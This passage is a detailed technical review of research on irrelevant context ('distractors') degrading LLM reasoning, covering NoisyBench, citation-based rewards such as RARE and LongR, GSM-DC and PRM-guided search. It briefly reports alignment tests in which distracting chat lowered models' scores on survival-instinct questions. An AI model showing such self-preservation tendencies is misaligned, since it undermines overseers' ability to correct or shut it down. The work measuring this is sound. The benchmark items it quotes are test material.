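RECKONING was tested on ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles made of short facts and rules. It averaged 82.5% accuracy with all the available distractors included, about seven per question. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned to read the same facts in its prompt averaged 70.9%. Both scored above 99% without distractors. Both also learned to recite the relevant facts, so the gap comes from where the model keeps the facts.

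In a second comparison, removing the recitation from RECKONING lowered its score by about 18 points with distractors but only about 1 point without them. This suggests that practice at selecting facts helps most when distractors are present. But the model trained without recitation had barely learned to store the facts, so some of the 18-point drop may reflect worse storage rather than worse selection.

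### Eleven datasets, four conditions

*Lost in the Noise*, from the Korean institute KAIST and LG AI Research, applied the idea to reasoning models in January 2026. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from 11 datasets. The datasets cover question answering over several documents, hard reasoning (including the AIME 2025 competition), tool use and alignment. The alignment questions are multiple-choice tests of social bias, self-awareness and survival instinct.

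Each question appears in four conditions: alone, after random documents, after random chat history, and after a hard negative. The document questions came with their own hard negatives. For the rest, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote text that resembles the question but shouldn't help answer it. Two further checks removed distractors that changed the answer or gave it away. Most distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens.

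| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

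The drops range from 7.6% of the clean score for Gemini 2.5 Flash with random documents to 80.6% for the DeepSeek 8B model with hard negatives. All seven models are from 2025.

The averages are harmonic means, which divide 11 by the sum of the reciprocals of the 11 scores:

*H* = 11 / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*₁₁)

One very low score can pull the harmonic average down almost by itself. The 80.6% drop depends on a single tool-use test, where the model's score of 0.8% accounts for 72% of the sum of reciprocals. The model's ordinary average falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the drop with hard negatives is 29% by the ordinary average and 38% by the harmonic one. These losses are still large, but "up to 80%" does not describe their size well.

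Some of the hard negatives may also change the right answer. BBQ, the test of social bias, often asks questions that the given facts can't settle. One question names two parents, Noor and Miguel, and asks which of them strictly obeys their husband. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. The hard negative added stories about the same people, including one in which Noor accepts her husband's view, and the model answered "Noor". That is a bad inference, but using the stories isn't obviously a mistake. The example of the small kiwis in GSM-NoOp raised a similar problem.

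The paper also argues that random text alone can make models misaligned. Its main evidence comes from tests with hard negatives, where Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0% to 60.5% on BBQ and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93.0% to 33.7%. With random documents, the two models still scored 90% and 87%. The survival-instinct questions support the claim better, since random chat history lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4% to 53.7%.

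### Similarity, reasoning length and attention

To find out what makes a distractor harmful, the team measured how similar each distractor was to its question, using numerical representations of the two texts, and sorted the pairs into five bins by similarity. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models reasoned for longer. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer reasoning, so the models seem to spend the extra effort checking text that looks relevant.

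A related test collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Without distractors, longer reasoning was associated with better answers on two datasets and worse ones on two others. With hard negatives, it was associated with worse answers on every dataset and model tested. Comparing answers to the same question rules out the simplest explanation, that hard questions get both long and wrong answers. The comparison doesn't show that length causes the errors, because a model that has already been misled may write more while trying to reconcile the facts. Capping reasoning length would test whether length causes the errors.

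The attention analysis is the closest to the bakery problem. Attention measures how strongly the model draws on each token as it writes. The analysis used simple arithmetic questions with irrelevant numbers added, such as the chance that a cat weighs 325 grams in a question that otherwise only mentions having a cat and a dog. Qwen3-4B-Thinking put much more attention on the irrelevant part when it got a question wrong than when it got one right. This is again a correlation, and a model must attend to a distractor a little to dismiss it.

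Other changes to the set-up helped only partly. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more robust, but most of the improvement came by 8 billion parameters, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did about equally well. Giving models tools such as a search function and a calculator raised their scores on clean questions but lowered them when there were distractors. Mixing several kinds of distractor hurt performance more than using any one kind of the same total length.

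### The training data and the reward

The team built its training set, NoisyInstruct, from an Nvidia collection of maths, coding, science, conversation and safety tasks. Each example has a question and an answer, and may also have a distractor, a hint or both. A hint is useful background that doesn't contain the answer. The hint for a problem about two tangents to a parabola, for example, explains that a tangent meets the curve at exactly one point and suggests a shortcut for adding up the unknowns.

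The Rationale-Aware Reward, or RARE, uses the hint as its gold passage. During reinforcement learning, the model copies or paraphrases the information it finds helpful between two reference tags. A judge model compares this with the gold passage and gives a reward of 1 or 0, on top of the rewards for a correct answer and the right format. (The judge is gpt-oss-20b in the paper's main text and gpt-oss-120b in its appendix.)

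The team used GRPO with three attempts per question. The extra reward could help when all three attempts reach the right answer but only one cites the right passage. With the answer reward alone, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from these attempts. If a correct answer and a correct citation each add 1 to the reward, the rewards are 2, 1 and 1, the advantages are about +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and training favours the attempt that cited the right passage. In the bakery problem, a solver that cites the 12 trays, the 6 rolls and the 40 sold but writes 12 × 6 = 62 would now get some reward.

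A solver that cites the same three facts but still subtracts the blue trays would earn the same reward, because RARE checks what the model cites. A PRM would score the subtraction step itself. Even so, the team found that the share of distracted reasoning fell during training with RARE.

### Four remedies compared

The team compared four remedies on three models. The first was a prompt with instructions for searching a large context. The second was SFT, which trained the model to write both the answer and the reference information. The third was reinforcement learning with the answer reward alone, and the fourth added RARE. The table gives harmonic means recalculated from the scores on the 11 datasets.

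| Model and distractor | Untrained | Prompting | SFT | Answer reward | Answer reward and RARE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | | | |
| Random documents | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6 |
| Random chat | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Hard negatives | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B** | | | | | |
| Random documents | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 24.4 |
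| Random chat | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| Hard negatives | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B** | | | | | |
| Random documents | 45.5 | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Random chat | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Hard negatives | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

RARE has the highest average in all nine rows, which is good evidence that it helps, but most of its leads are small. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, the paper gives RARE's average as 55.5 instead of 44.6, which inflates the gain over the untrained model from 8.9 points to 19.8. Even the corrected lead of 6.5 points over the answer reward comes mostly from BBEH-Mini, a set of logic puzzles, where the score rose from 15.9% to 33.4%. Without that jump, the lead would be about 1.2 points.

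On the 30-billion-parameter model, RARE beat the answer reward by 0.2 to 2.1 points and improved on no training by 1 to 3 points. A larger model may have less to learn from this reward, or it may need harder training data.

After training with RARE, none of the models matched its original score on clean questions. With hard negatives, the DeepSeek model scored 25.6 after training, compared with 32.4 on clean questions before training. Qwen3-30B-A3B ended about 14 points below its original clean score and Qwen3-4B about 25 points below. The trained models' sensitivity to distractors is probably larger than these gaps, because training with RARE also raised accuracy on clean questions.

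The two Qwen gaps are rough because the paper's two tables give different scores for the untrained models. With hard negatives, Qwen3-4B starts at 24.6 in the training experiments, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which the appendix names as the model the team trained, scores 32.7 in the benchmark results. On AIME 2025, the two scores are 14.4% and 59.3%. The training experiments may have used an older version of the model or given it less room to reason. If they used the same model, RARE gained less than a point over the higher baseline with hard negatives, and the trained model did slightly worse than that baseline with random documents.

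It is also unclear what models learn from RARE. Most NoisyBench questions outside the document tasks come with a distractor but no useful passage. In one example, a RARE-trained model answers a physics question correctly and puts its own calculation in the reference tags. Any gain on such questions must come from something other than finding relevant information, perhaps a habit of returning to the question.

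### Why SFT failed here and worked at Amazon

SFT lowered the averages of both Qwen models by 8 to 15 points in every condition. The team attributes the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older abilities. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon found almost the opposite. In their study, SFT recovered much of the accuracy lost to planted tasks, though the two studies also differ in nearly everything else.

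| | Amazon study | NoisyInstruct and NoisyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor | A second task, with an instruction to follow it | Documents or chat that give no instruction about the question |
| Training responses | Correct answers from three reasoning models, filtered for quality | Answers from an existing dataset, with the reference information |
| Choice of examples | Prompts that misled at least one model | Distractors and hints filtered for quality, with some clean examples |
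| Test distractors | Same categories and wording as in training | New sources, with low similarity to the training text |

The kind of distractor probably explains much of the difference in gains. A model can resist planted tasks by learning a single rule: ignore them. No such rule works for hard negatives, because the model has to judge how useful each passage is. The test distractors in NoisyBench were also less familiar, with a measured similarity to the training distractors of only 15% to 31%.

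Neither point explains why SFT did harm, but the source of the responses might. One of the three models that wrote the Amazon responses was a larger Qwen3 model, so Qwen3-4B was partly learning to imitate a model from its own family, and its clean accuracy hardly changed. NoisyInstruct's answers came from a general collection and may have changed how the Qwen models reasoned.

The results for the two model families that both studies trained fit this explanation. In the Amazon study, SFT helped Qwen3-4B far more than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. With NoisyInstruct, by contrast, Qwen3-4B did worse in every setting, while the DeepSeek model improved from 6.3 to 14.7 with hard negatives. It arguably improved with random documents too, since its ordinary average rose from 36.2 to 41.3 and its harmonic mean dropped only because one tool-use score fell from 1.7% to 1.1%.

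This is still a guess, since it comes from two studies that varied many things at once. A cleaner test would keep NoisyInstruct's prompts and replace the answers with correct ones written by the model being trained. So far, the evidence shows only that SFT on distractors can work against a familiar attack and can also do serious damage.

### Doing without a gold passage

RARE requires a label identifying the relevant passage. For NoisyInstruct, a model wrote that passage, so the label was available, but real documents seldom have one. Three other methods from 2026 base the reward on something other than this label.

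Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, reward quotations without any labels. The paper first appeared in February and has an October version. While reasoning, the solver quotes text from a long document in square brackets, and a second, frozen model measures how much easier each quotation *s* is to predict once it has seen the question and the document:

*r*(*s*) = 1 − *L*(*s* | question, document) / *L*(*s*)

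The loss *L* is the average negative log probability of the tokens. If a quotation has a loss of 4.0 without the document and 0.4 with it, the reward is 0.9. The total reward is the average over all quotations, so adding low-value quotations reduces it.

This method can also reward irrelevant quotations, because almost any exact quotation is easier to predict when the model can copy it from the document. "Five of the trays are blue" would earn a good reward, because it is in the problem and hard to guess otherwise. Yu and colleagues tested this with irrelevant sentences containing rare names, numbers or other specific facts. The relevant sentence always scored higher, by 0.25 to 0.40 on average, but irrelevant quotations could still earn positive rewards. A solver that can't find the evidence therefore does better by quoting a distractor than by quoting nothing, which earns zero.

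The reward improved accuracy. On LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 36.2% with LongR and 32.8% with an answer reward alone. The answer-only model scored 31.8% when it also had instructions to quote, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the gain. The "over 9%" gain in the paper's abstract is relative to the model before reinforcement learning.

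Distractor use, however, hardly changed. In a test that hides one relevant fact in a long text, Yu and colleagues counted how often each model quoted anything else, and LongR's count was "nearly identical" to the answer-only model's. They reasonably take this as a sign that the reward doesn't encourage careless quoting, but it also means a model can get better at using long documents without getting better at ignoring distractors.

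*MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) rewards evidence by its effect on the answer. The solver keeps a list of evidence in which it can add, link or delete items, and a frozen model measures how well the current list predicts the correct answer. Suppose the bakery answer has a loss of 2.0 with no evidence, 0.5 with the three relevant facts, and 0.8 when the fact about the blue trays is added. The list's value is the share of the loss it removes, so adding that fact lowers the value from 0.75 to 0.60, and deleting it earns a reward of 0.15. But if the frozen model already ignores the fact, deleting it earns no reward.

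MAVEN's reward needs the correct answer but no gold passage, and it did better than a reward that used one. Gao and Marttinen trained the same three models with a reward for matching the gold evidence, which is close to RARE. On LongBench v2, this reward improved scores by only 1.0 to 1.3 points over the answer reward alone, while MAVEN improved them by 4.6 to 5.3. MAVEN's final lists also kept fewer distractors.

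A third approach keeps the labels but produces them automatically. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, pick one to three short passages from a document and have a model write a question that those passages answer. The chosen passages become the key evidence and the rest of the document becomes the distractor. The reward, called GEAR, counts how many three-token runs in the reasoning also occur in each part:

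reward = answer + 0.1 × overlap with key evidence − 0.3 × overlap with the rest

The reward for key evidence helped only when combined with the penalty. On tests with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 70.2% with the answer reward alone. Adding only the reward for key evidence lowered this to 61.9%, and adding the penalty as well raised it to 74.8%. The two larger models showed the same pattern. Without the penalty, the solver copied more of everything, and on one benchmark its reasoning became twice as long. The penalty alone also lowered accuracy, because it discouraged the solver from using the prompt at all.

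RARE has no separate penalty for citing distractors, but it didn't backfire in this way. One reason may be that its judge is given only a marked citation, so copying throughout the reasoning earns no reward. GEAR's word count is cruder, because a solver that writes "five of the trays are blue, but the colour doesn't matter" would lose reward for repeating the distractor even though its reasoning is correct.

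GEAR's automatic labels can also miss relevant passages. A model checks each question by answering it from the chosen passages alone, which shows that those passages are sufficient but not that the rest of the document is irrelevant. If another passage states the same fact in different words, a solver that quotes it receives the penalty for a distractor.

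## A controlled test of distractor training and step scoring together

The studies of distractor training and of PRMs used different problems, so their gains are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues tested both methods on one benchmark, GSM-DC (Grade School Math with Distracting Context). A program generates the problems, so the researchers know how many distractors each one contains and which quantities a correct solution must use.

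### Building a problem from a graph

Each problem starts as a graph. Every node is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second quantity depends on the first. The arrows never form a loop, so the program can order the quantities so that each comes after everything it depends on. It then picks a path that ends at the quantity to solve for. The number of steps on this path sets the difficulty.

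Quantities off the path become distractors. They may depend on quantities in the solution, but the solution never depends on them, so adding one can't change the answer. The program turns each definition into a sentence and shuffles the sentences. The vocabulary and sentence templates come from iGSM, a generator of school maths problems introduced in *Physics of Language Models* (2024).

One of the paper's examples, slightly reworded, is about supermarkets:

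> The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. The Engineering Campus has 4. The Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets. The number of Seafood Supermarkets on the Arts Campus equals the total of its T&T Supermarkets, its Meat Markets and the Science Park's Zion Markets. The Arts Campus has 4 times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. How many Meat Markets does the Arts Campus have?

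To keep the numbers small, all arithmetic is modulo 5, so only the remainder after dividing by 5 counts. The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, so the Science Park has 3 + 1 = 4 Zion Markets. The Arts Campus therefore has 4 × 4 = 16 Meat Markets, which is 1 modulo 5.

The Engineering Campus's supermarkets and the Seafood Supermarkets are distractors. The second is probably the stronger distractor, because it depends on all three quantities in the solution. A solver that works it out gets 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, or 3 modulo 5, which is correct but not needed for the answer.

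The distractors in GSM-DC clearly don't affect the answer, whereas a reader could argue that the small kiwis in GSM-NoOp do. But ruling them out takes less judgement than ruling out the blue trays in the bakery problem. A GSM-DC solver can find every relevant quantity by following the definitions back from the question, while a solver of the bakery problem has to work out what the number of rolls depends on without being told.

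### Checking the path and the arithmetic

A parser reads each solution and gives it two all-or-nothing scores. Path accuracy requires the solution to use every quantity and dependency it needs and no others, but ignores calculation errors. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be correct. In one sample, GPT-4o-mini chose the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 as 0 instead of 4, so its solution passed on path accuracy but failed on step accuracy.

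(The formal definition of step accuracy in the paper leaves out the path. But Yang and colleagues describe path accuracy as a relaxed version of step accuracy, and it is never the lower of the two in their results, so step accuracy evidently covers both.)

Path accuracy is a strict test of distraction, because a solver that calculates the number of Seafood Supermarkets fails even if it then ignores the result. A solver also fails if it forgets a quantity it needs, which can happen without any distractors. Still, either score is more informative than the final answer, since a random guess among the five possible answers is right a fifth of the time.

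### Prompting and the power law

Yang and colleagues first tested six models without training them. Each prompt contained five worked examples and a background section that listed how the quantities were related. The problems had 2 to 5 steps and 1 to 15 distractors, with 100 problems for each combination.

At five steps, going from 1 distractor to 15 lowered Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. Both models lost 24 points, even with the background section to help them. Their low scores with a single distractor suggest that much of the difficulty didn't come from distractors. The models also had to calculate modulo 5, follow a rigid format and treat anything the problem didn't mention as zero.

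These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do much better. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found that adding 10,000 tokens of made-up words changed gpt-5.5's average accuracy by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, although some individual answers flipped. However, made-up words are much easier to dismiss than a distractor such as a Seafood Supermarket, and the study did not include GSM-DC.

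Yang and colleagues describe the rise in errors as a power law, where *m* is the number of distractors and *c* is the error rate with one distractor:

error rate ≈ *c* × *m*^*δ*

A larger exponent *δ* means that errors grow faster. For Grok-3-Beta, the paper reports an exponent of about 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five, and concludes that longer problems make models more vulnerable to distractors.

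The second exponent can't be right. Grok-3-Beta's error rate at five steps was 57% with one distractor, and an exponent of 0.49 would put it above 100% with four. The error rate actually rose to 81% with 15 distractors, which gives an exponent of ln(81/57)/ln(15), or about 0.13. GPT-4.1's rise from 74% to 98% gives about 0.10. Fitting a curve to all 15 points would change these estimates slightly, but not enough to reach 0.49.

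With an exponent of 0.13, the error rate grows by about the same proportion on five-step problems as on two-step problems. Longer problems can still lose more percentage points of accuracy if their error rate starts higher. For example, an exponent of 0.11 multiplies the error rate by 1.35 over 15 distractors, which raises a 10% error rate to 13.5% and a 57% error rate to 77%.

### Training the solver

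Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, on 30,000 problems with 2 to 15 steps. They then tested it on problems of the same lengths and on out-of-distribution problems with 16 to 22 steps. Updating all the weights, which the paper calls continued pretraining, worked better than LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

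The test compared five training sets: one without distractors, three with light, medium or hard distractors, and one with a mixture. Harder sets have more distractors per problem. In one sample, the same two-step problem has one irrelevant sentence at the light level and 14 at the hard level. The solution is identical at both levels and never mentions the distractors, so the model learns to ignore them by imitation.

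The table gives step accuracy. The distractor columns average tests at the light, medium and hard levels.

| Training problems | 2–15 steps, clean (%) | 2–15 steps, distractors (%) | 16–22 steps, clean (%) | 16–22 steps, distractors (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Light distractors | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium distractors | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
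| Hard distractors | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixed | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

At the trained lengths, the solver trained on clean problems lost 46 points when distractors appeared, while the one trained on hard distractors lost just over 4, with no loss of clean accuracy. Unlike the robustness tests in the Amazon study and Seirênes, this experiment included a control model with the same amount of ordinary training, so the improvement must come from the distractors.

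The same generator and templates produced the training and test distractors, so the solver may have learned to ignore only this kind. Testing it on GSM-IC or on problems like the bakery one would show whether the skill carries over to other distractors.

The solver trained on light distractors did worse than the clean-trained one on long problems, both with distractors (6.9% against 13.2%) and without them (7.1% against 17.1%). This is strange because its training data was nearly clean. The program limits the size of each graph, so long problems leave less room for distractors, and "light" problems with 11 or more steps contain none. A few irrelevant sentences in the shorter problems shouldn't have more than halved accuracy on long clean ones.

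Yang and colleagues give a single result for each training set, so an unlucky run or an unnoticed difference in the data could be responsible. The same doubt applies to their claim that the difficulty of distractors matters more than their variety, because that claim depends mainly on hard training beating mixed training by about 5 points. Variation between runs is much less likely to explain the 42-point gap between hard and clean training.

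### Why longer problems still fail

On problems with 16 to 22 steps, the solver trained on hard distractors scored 18.6% with distractors and 19.9% without. Its accuracy was low even without distractors, so problem length explains most of the failure.

The 1.3-point gap understates the harm from distractors because a third of the "distractor" tests at these lengths were light ones that contained no distractors. Accuracy was 22.7% with no distractors, 18.4% with one and 14.6% with two or more. Two or more of these irrelevant sentences therefore cut accuracy by more than a third.

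Accuracy also fell faster with problem length than compounding errors alone would explain. The solver trained on mixed distractors got 33.3% of 16-step problems right and 6.3% of 22-step problems. If each step had stayed as reliable as it was at 16 steps, the solver would have gotten about 22% of the 22-step problems right.

One reason may be that longer problems create their own distractors. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) studied why models fine-tuned to write out their working fail on longer versions of simple tasks. It examined how models encode position, when they stop writing, and distractors, and attributed the failures mainly to distractors. In the last step of a 20-step GSM-DC problem, the model has to pick its inputs from 19 earlier quantities, most of which are relevant to the problem but not to that step.

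The training set may be another reason. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with only 124 million parameters on iGSM problems of up to 15 operations. They generated new problems throughout training, whereas Yang and colleagues went over the same 30,000 problems 50 times. At 20 operations, 77.0% of the smaller model's solutions had both a correct answer and a valid derivation. The Llama model trained on mixed distractors had a step accuracy of 10.0% at 20 steps. Slight differences in how the two studies count steps and check solutions can hardly explain so large a gap. Much of the failure on long problems is probably due to how Yang and colleagues trained their solver.

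Puduppully and colleagues expanded the world described in each problem to add more irrelevant sentences. These extra distractors still made the better-trained model perform worse, but only on long problems.

| Operations | Irrelevant sentences, standard → wide | Accuracy, standard (%) | Accuracy, wide (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 3 → 11 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 20 | 1 → 6 | 84.5 | 67.6 |

The wider problems also differ from the training data in structure, so the extra sentences may not explain the whole drop. But the result agrees with GSM-DC's finding that a solver can ignore distractors almost perfectly at familiar lengths and still lose accuracy because of them on longer problems.

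Puduppully and colleagues also tested why the model skips irrelevant quantities. When they trained a model on solutions that calculated everything in the problem, it also calculated every quantity, and 60% of its solutions to 15-operation problems included needless steps. About the same share of the problems contained irrelevant quantities. The standard model, trained on minimal solutions, wrote needless steps in 0.1% of cases.

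They then took the standard problems and asked for a quantity in the middle of the chain instead of the last one. The standard model added needless steps to 3.7% of its correct solutions at 20 operations, up from 0.4%. Most of these steps led towards the quantity originally asked for. To some extent, the model had learned to calculate towards the end of the chain without checking which quantity was asked for. GSM-DC's distractors can block this shortcut, because a distractor may come after the answer, as the Seafood Supermarkets do. That might be one reason training on many distractors worked so well.

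### A PRM that learns about relevance

Yang and colleagues trained their PRM on solutions that a fine-tuned model wrote for 6,000 problems with up to 15 steps. They added distractors to the problems and used the parser to label the steps. The parser marks a step as wrong if it contains an irrelevant quantity, a wrong calculation or an undefined symbol, so it would reject 12 − 5 = 7 in the bakery problem.

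The labels aren't always in the right place, though. In the paper's one example of a flawed solution, the task is to count the cells in a respiratory mucosa. The solver calculates a count of muscle cells in the vocal cords as 3 × 4 = 12, or 2 modulo 5. The parser labels this step negative, although it is correct and necessary. The mistake comes a few steps later, when the solver subtracts this count instead of the one the problem specifies. The parser seems to have identified the misused quantity and marked the step where it first appeared.

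Both numbers are 2, so the solver reaches the right answer, 1, despite its mistake. Modulo 5, two unrelated numbers will match about one time in five. Wrong inputs were also the most common flaw behind correct answers in tests by Puduppully and colleagues. At 20 operations, 256 invalid derivations reached the right answer, so all of them would have earned an outcome reward. Of these, 197 failed because a step used the wrong inputs, and none failed because of arithmetic.

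### What the search adds

At test time, the PRM guides a beam search over the solver's steps. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the search keeps two of four candidates each round. The table shows step accuracy on problems with distractors before and after they added the search.

| Solver's training | 2–15 steps (%) | Gain (points) | 16–22 steps (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
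| Clean | 35.9 → 36.4 | 0.5 | 13.2 → 15.8 | 2.6 |
| Light distractors | 64.8 → 66.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 → 9.6 | 2.7 |
| Medium distractors | 65.8 → 70.1 | 4.3 | 7.2 → 13.5 | 6.3 |
| Hard distractors | 78.0 → 79.5 | 1.5 | 18.6 → 24.2 | 5.6 |
| Mixed | 73.2 → 75.8 | 2.6 | 15.3 → 19.1 | 3.7 |

At the trained lengths, distractor training raised accuracy by 42 points, and the search then added only 1.5. On longer problems, training added 5.4 points and the search added 5.6.

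Distractor training and step scoring together raised accuracy on the longer problems by 11.0 points, from 13.2% to 24.2%. Their separate gains over the clean-trained solver add up to only 8.0 points. The methods may help each other, since a search can keep a good step only if the solver proposes one, but the 3-point difference could also be due to chance.

The PRM doesn't need to be very good to produce gains of this size. If all the long problems had 19 steps, per-step accuracy would only have to improve from about 91.5% to 92.8% to raise accuracy on those problems from 18.6% to 24.2%.

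### Filtering, arithmetic or extra attempts

Better arithmetic can explain very little of the gain on long problems. For the solver trained on mixed distractors, step accuracy and path accuracy were identical at six of the seven lengths and differed by 0.6 points at the other. Almost every failed solution had the wrong path, so correcting its arithmetic wouldn't have made it right. The solver trained on clean data shows the same pattern, but Yang and colleagues don't give both scores for the solvers trained only on medium or only on hard distractors.

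The PRM does not seem to help mainly by rejecting steps that use distractors. If it did, the clean-trained solver should have benefited most, because distractors lowered its score on the shorter problems by 46 points, but the search recovered only half a point. Nearly all of this solver's candidates may have used distractors, leaving the PRM nothing better to select. Alternatively, the PRM might have missed the clean-trained solver's mistakes because it was trained on a fine-tuned model's solutions. Either explanation would limit the PRM's value as a substitute for distractor training.

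Yang and colleagues ran the search only on problems with distractors, so their results don't show how much it adds on clean problems. A similar gain on clean problems would mean that the PRM mostly catches wrong inputs of every kind.

They also have no baseline with equal computation. The search explores several candidates per step, while the solver it is compared with writes one solution. A majority vote over the same number of solutions might have produced some of the gain without a PRM. Best-of-N selection with the same PRM might also have produced some of it, and including that baseline would show whether scoring steps during the search is better than scoring finished solutions.

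Studies that compare step-by-step search with best-of-N on ordinary maths problems give little reason to expect search to do much better. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026), Phi-3.5-mini scored 66.4% on MATH-500 with search and 65.8% with best-of-N, both with 64 candidates. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, search scored 87.5% and a variant of best-of-N scored 88.8%. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) likewise found that tree search was no better than best-of-N, even though it used more computation.

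The second study also found that the PRM's scores became less reliable as solutions got longer. On GSM-DC, by contrast, the search helped most on problems longer than any in the PRM's training data. The rigid format of GSM-DC solutions may make steps easier to judge at any length. But longer problems also leave more errors for extra attempts to fix, so the larger improvement could be due to either the PRM or the sampling.

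### Larger models

All the training results come from one model with a billion parameters, which Yang and colleagues attribute to limited computing resources. No one seems to have published a repeat of either the distractor training or the search on a larger model.

The closest work, *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), tested four base models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM-DC. Distractors lowered these models' accuracy too. Without training the models, the team looked for attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) that read irrelevant text while contributing less to the correct answer. Preventing about ten of these heads, or 1% of the total, from reading the context recovered 57.3% of the accuracy lost on GSM-DC. Blocking 20 heads recovered only 28.8%, probably because some of the extra ones also read useful information.

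In another experiment, Kukreja and colleagues replaced a model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, and at every token it then wrote, with the state from the same problem without distractors. This recovered 96.7% of the loss. Even with the distractors still in the prompt, a model could therefore solve most of these problems once the distractors' effect on its internal state was removed.

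Neither fix can replace distractor training. The first would require someone to mark the part of the prompt to block in advance, in this case the sentence about the blue trays. The second requires a clean copy of the problem, which a real user wouldn't have.

Distractor training may also help a larger solver less, since size alone made models more robust in *Lost in the Noise*, at least up to about 8 billion parameters.

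## How distractible trained reasoning models still are, and the explanations offered

No published distractor test seems to cover the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 and Gemini 4. The newest results are for models about a generation older. The best of those lose only a point or two on hard logic problems when distractors are added, while some others lose nearly ten.

### The newest models tested

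*QMFOL* has the most useful comparison because it tests several 2026 models on logic problems with up to 20 distractor rules. Each distractor shares a term with a real rule but changes no conclusion. For example, if the real rule is that students who pass the exam and take the final course can graduate, a distractor might be that students who pass the exam and play chess can graduate. Each level has 576 problems. The losses below were calculated before rounding.

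| Model | No distractors (%) | 20 distractors (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1 | 96.4 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92.4 | 89.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2 | 87.8 | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 76.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1 | 54.7 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no thinking | 87.7 | 66.1 | 21.5 |

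The top two models performed well, but GPT-5.4's wrong answers still rose from 11 to 21, and Gemini's from 2 to 7.

Smaller open models vary a lot in how distractible they are. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* tests models on problems that take four steps to solve but include up to 128 irrelevant rules. Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b solved every problem even with 128 irrelevant rules, as did two non-reasoning models, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, fell to 65% accuracy with 64.

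Average accuracy can also stay stable while success rates on individual questions change. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, made-up words barely changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy. Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times with the words and 20 times without, then averaged the absolute change in success rate across questions. If the success rate rises by 20 points on one of two questions and falls by 20 on the other, average accuracy doesn't change, but this instability measure is 20 points.

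GPT-5.5, run without reasoning, had an instability of at most 4.9 points on any of four benchmarks after a correction for sampling noise. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, its success rate fell by up to 12.2 points, while that of GPT-5.4, also run without reasoning, fell by up to 26.2. The affected questions differed between models, so nobody could list the risky ones in advance.

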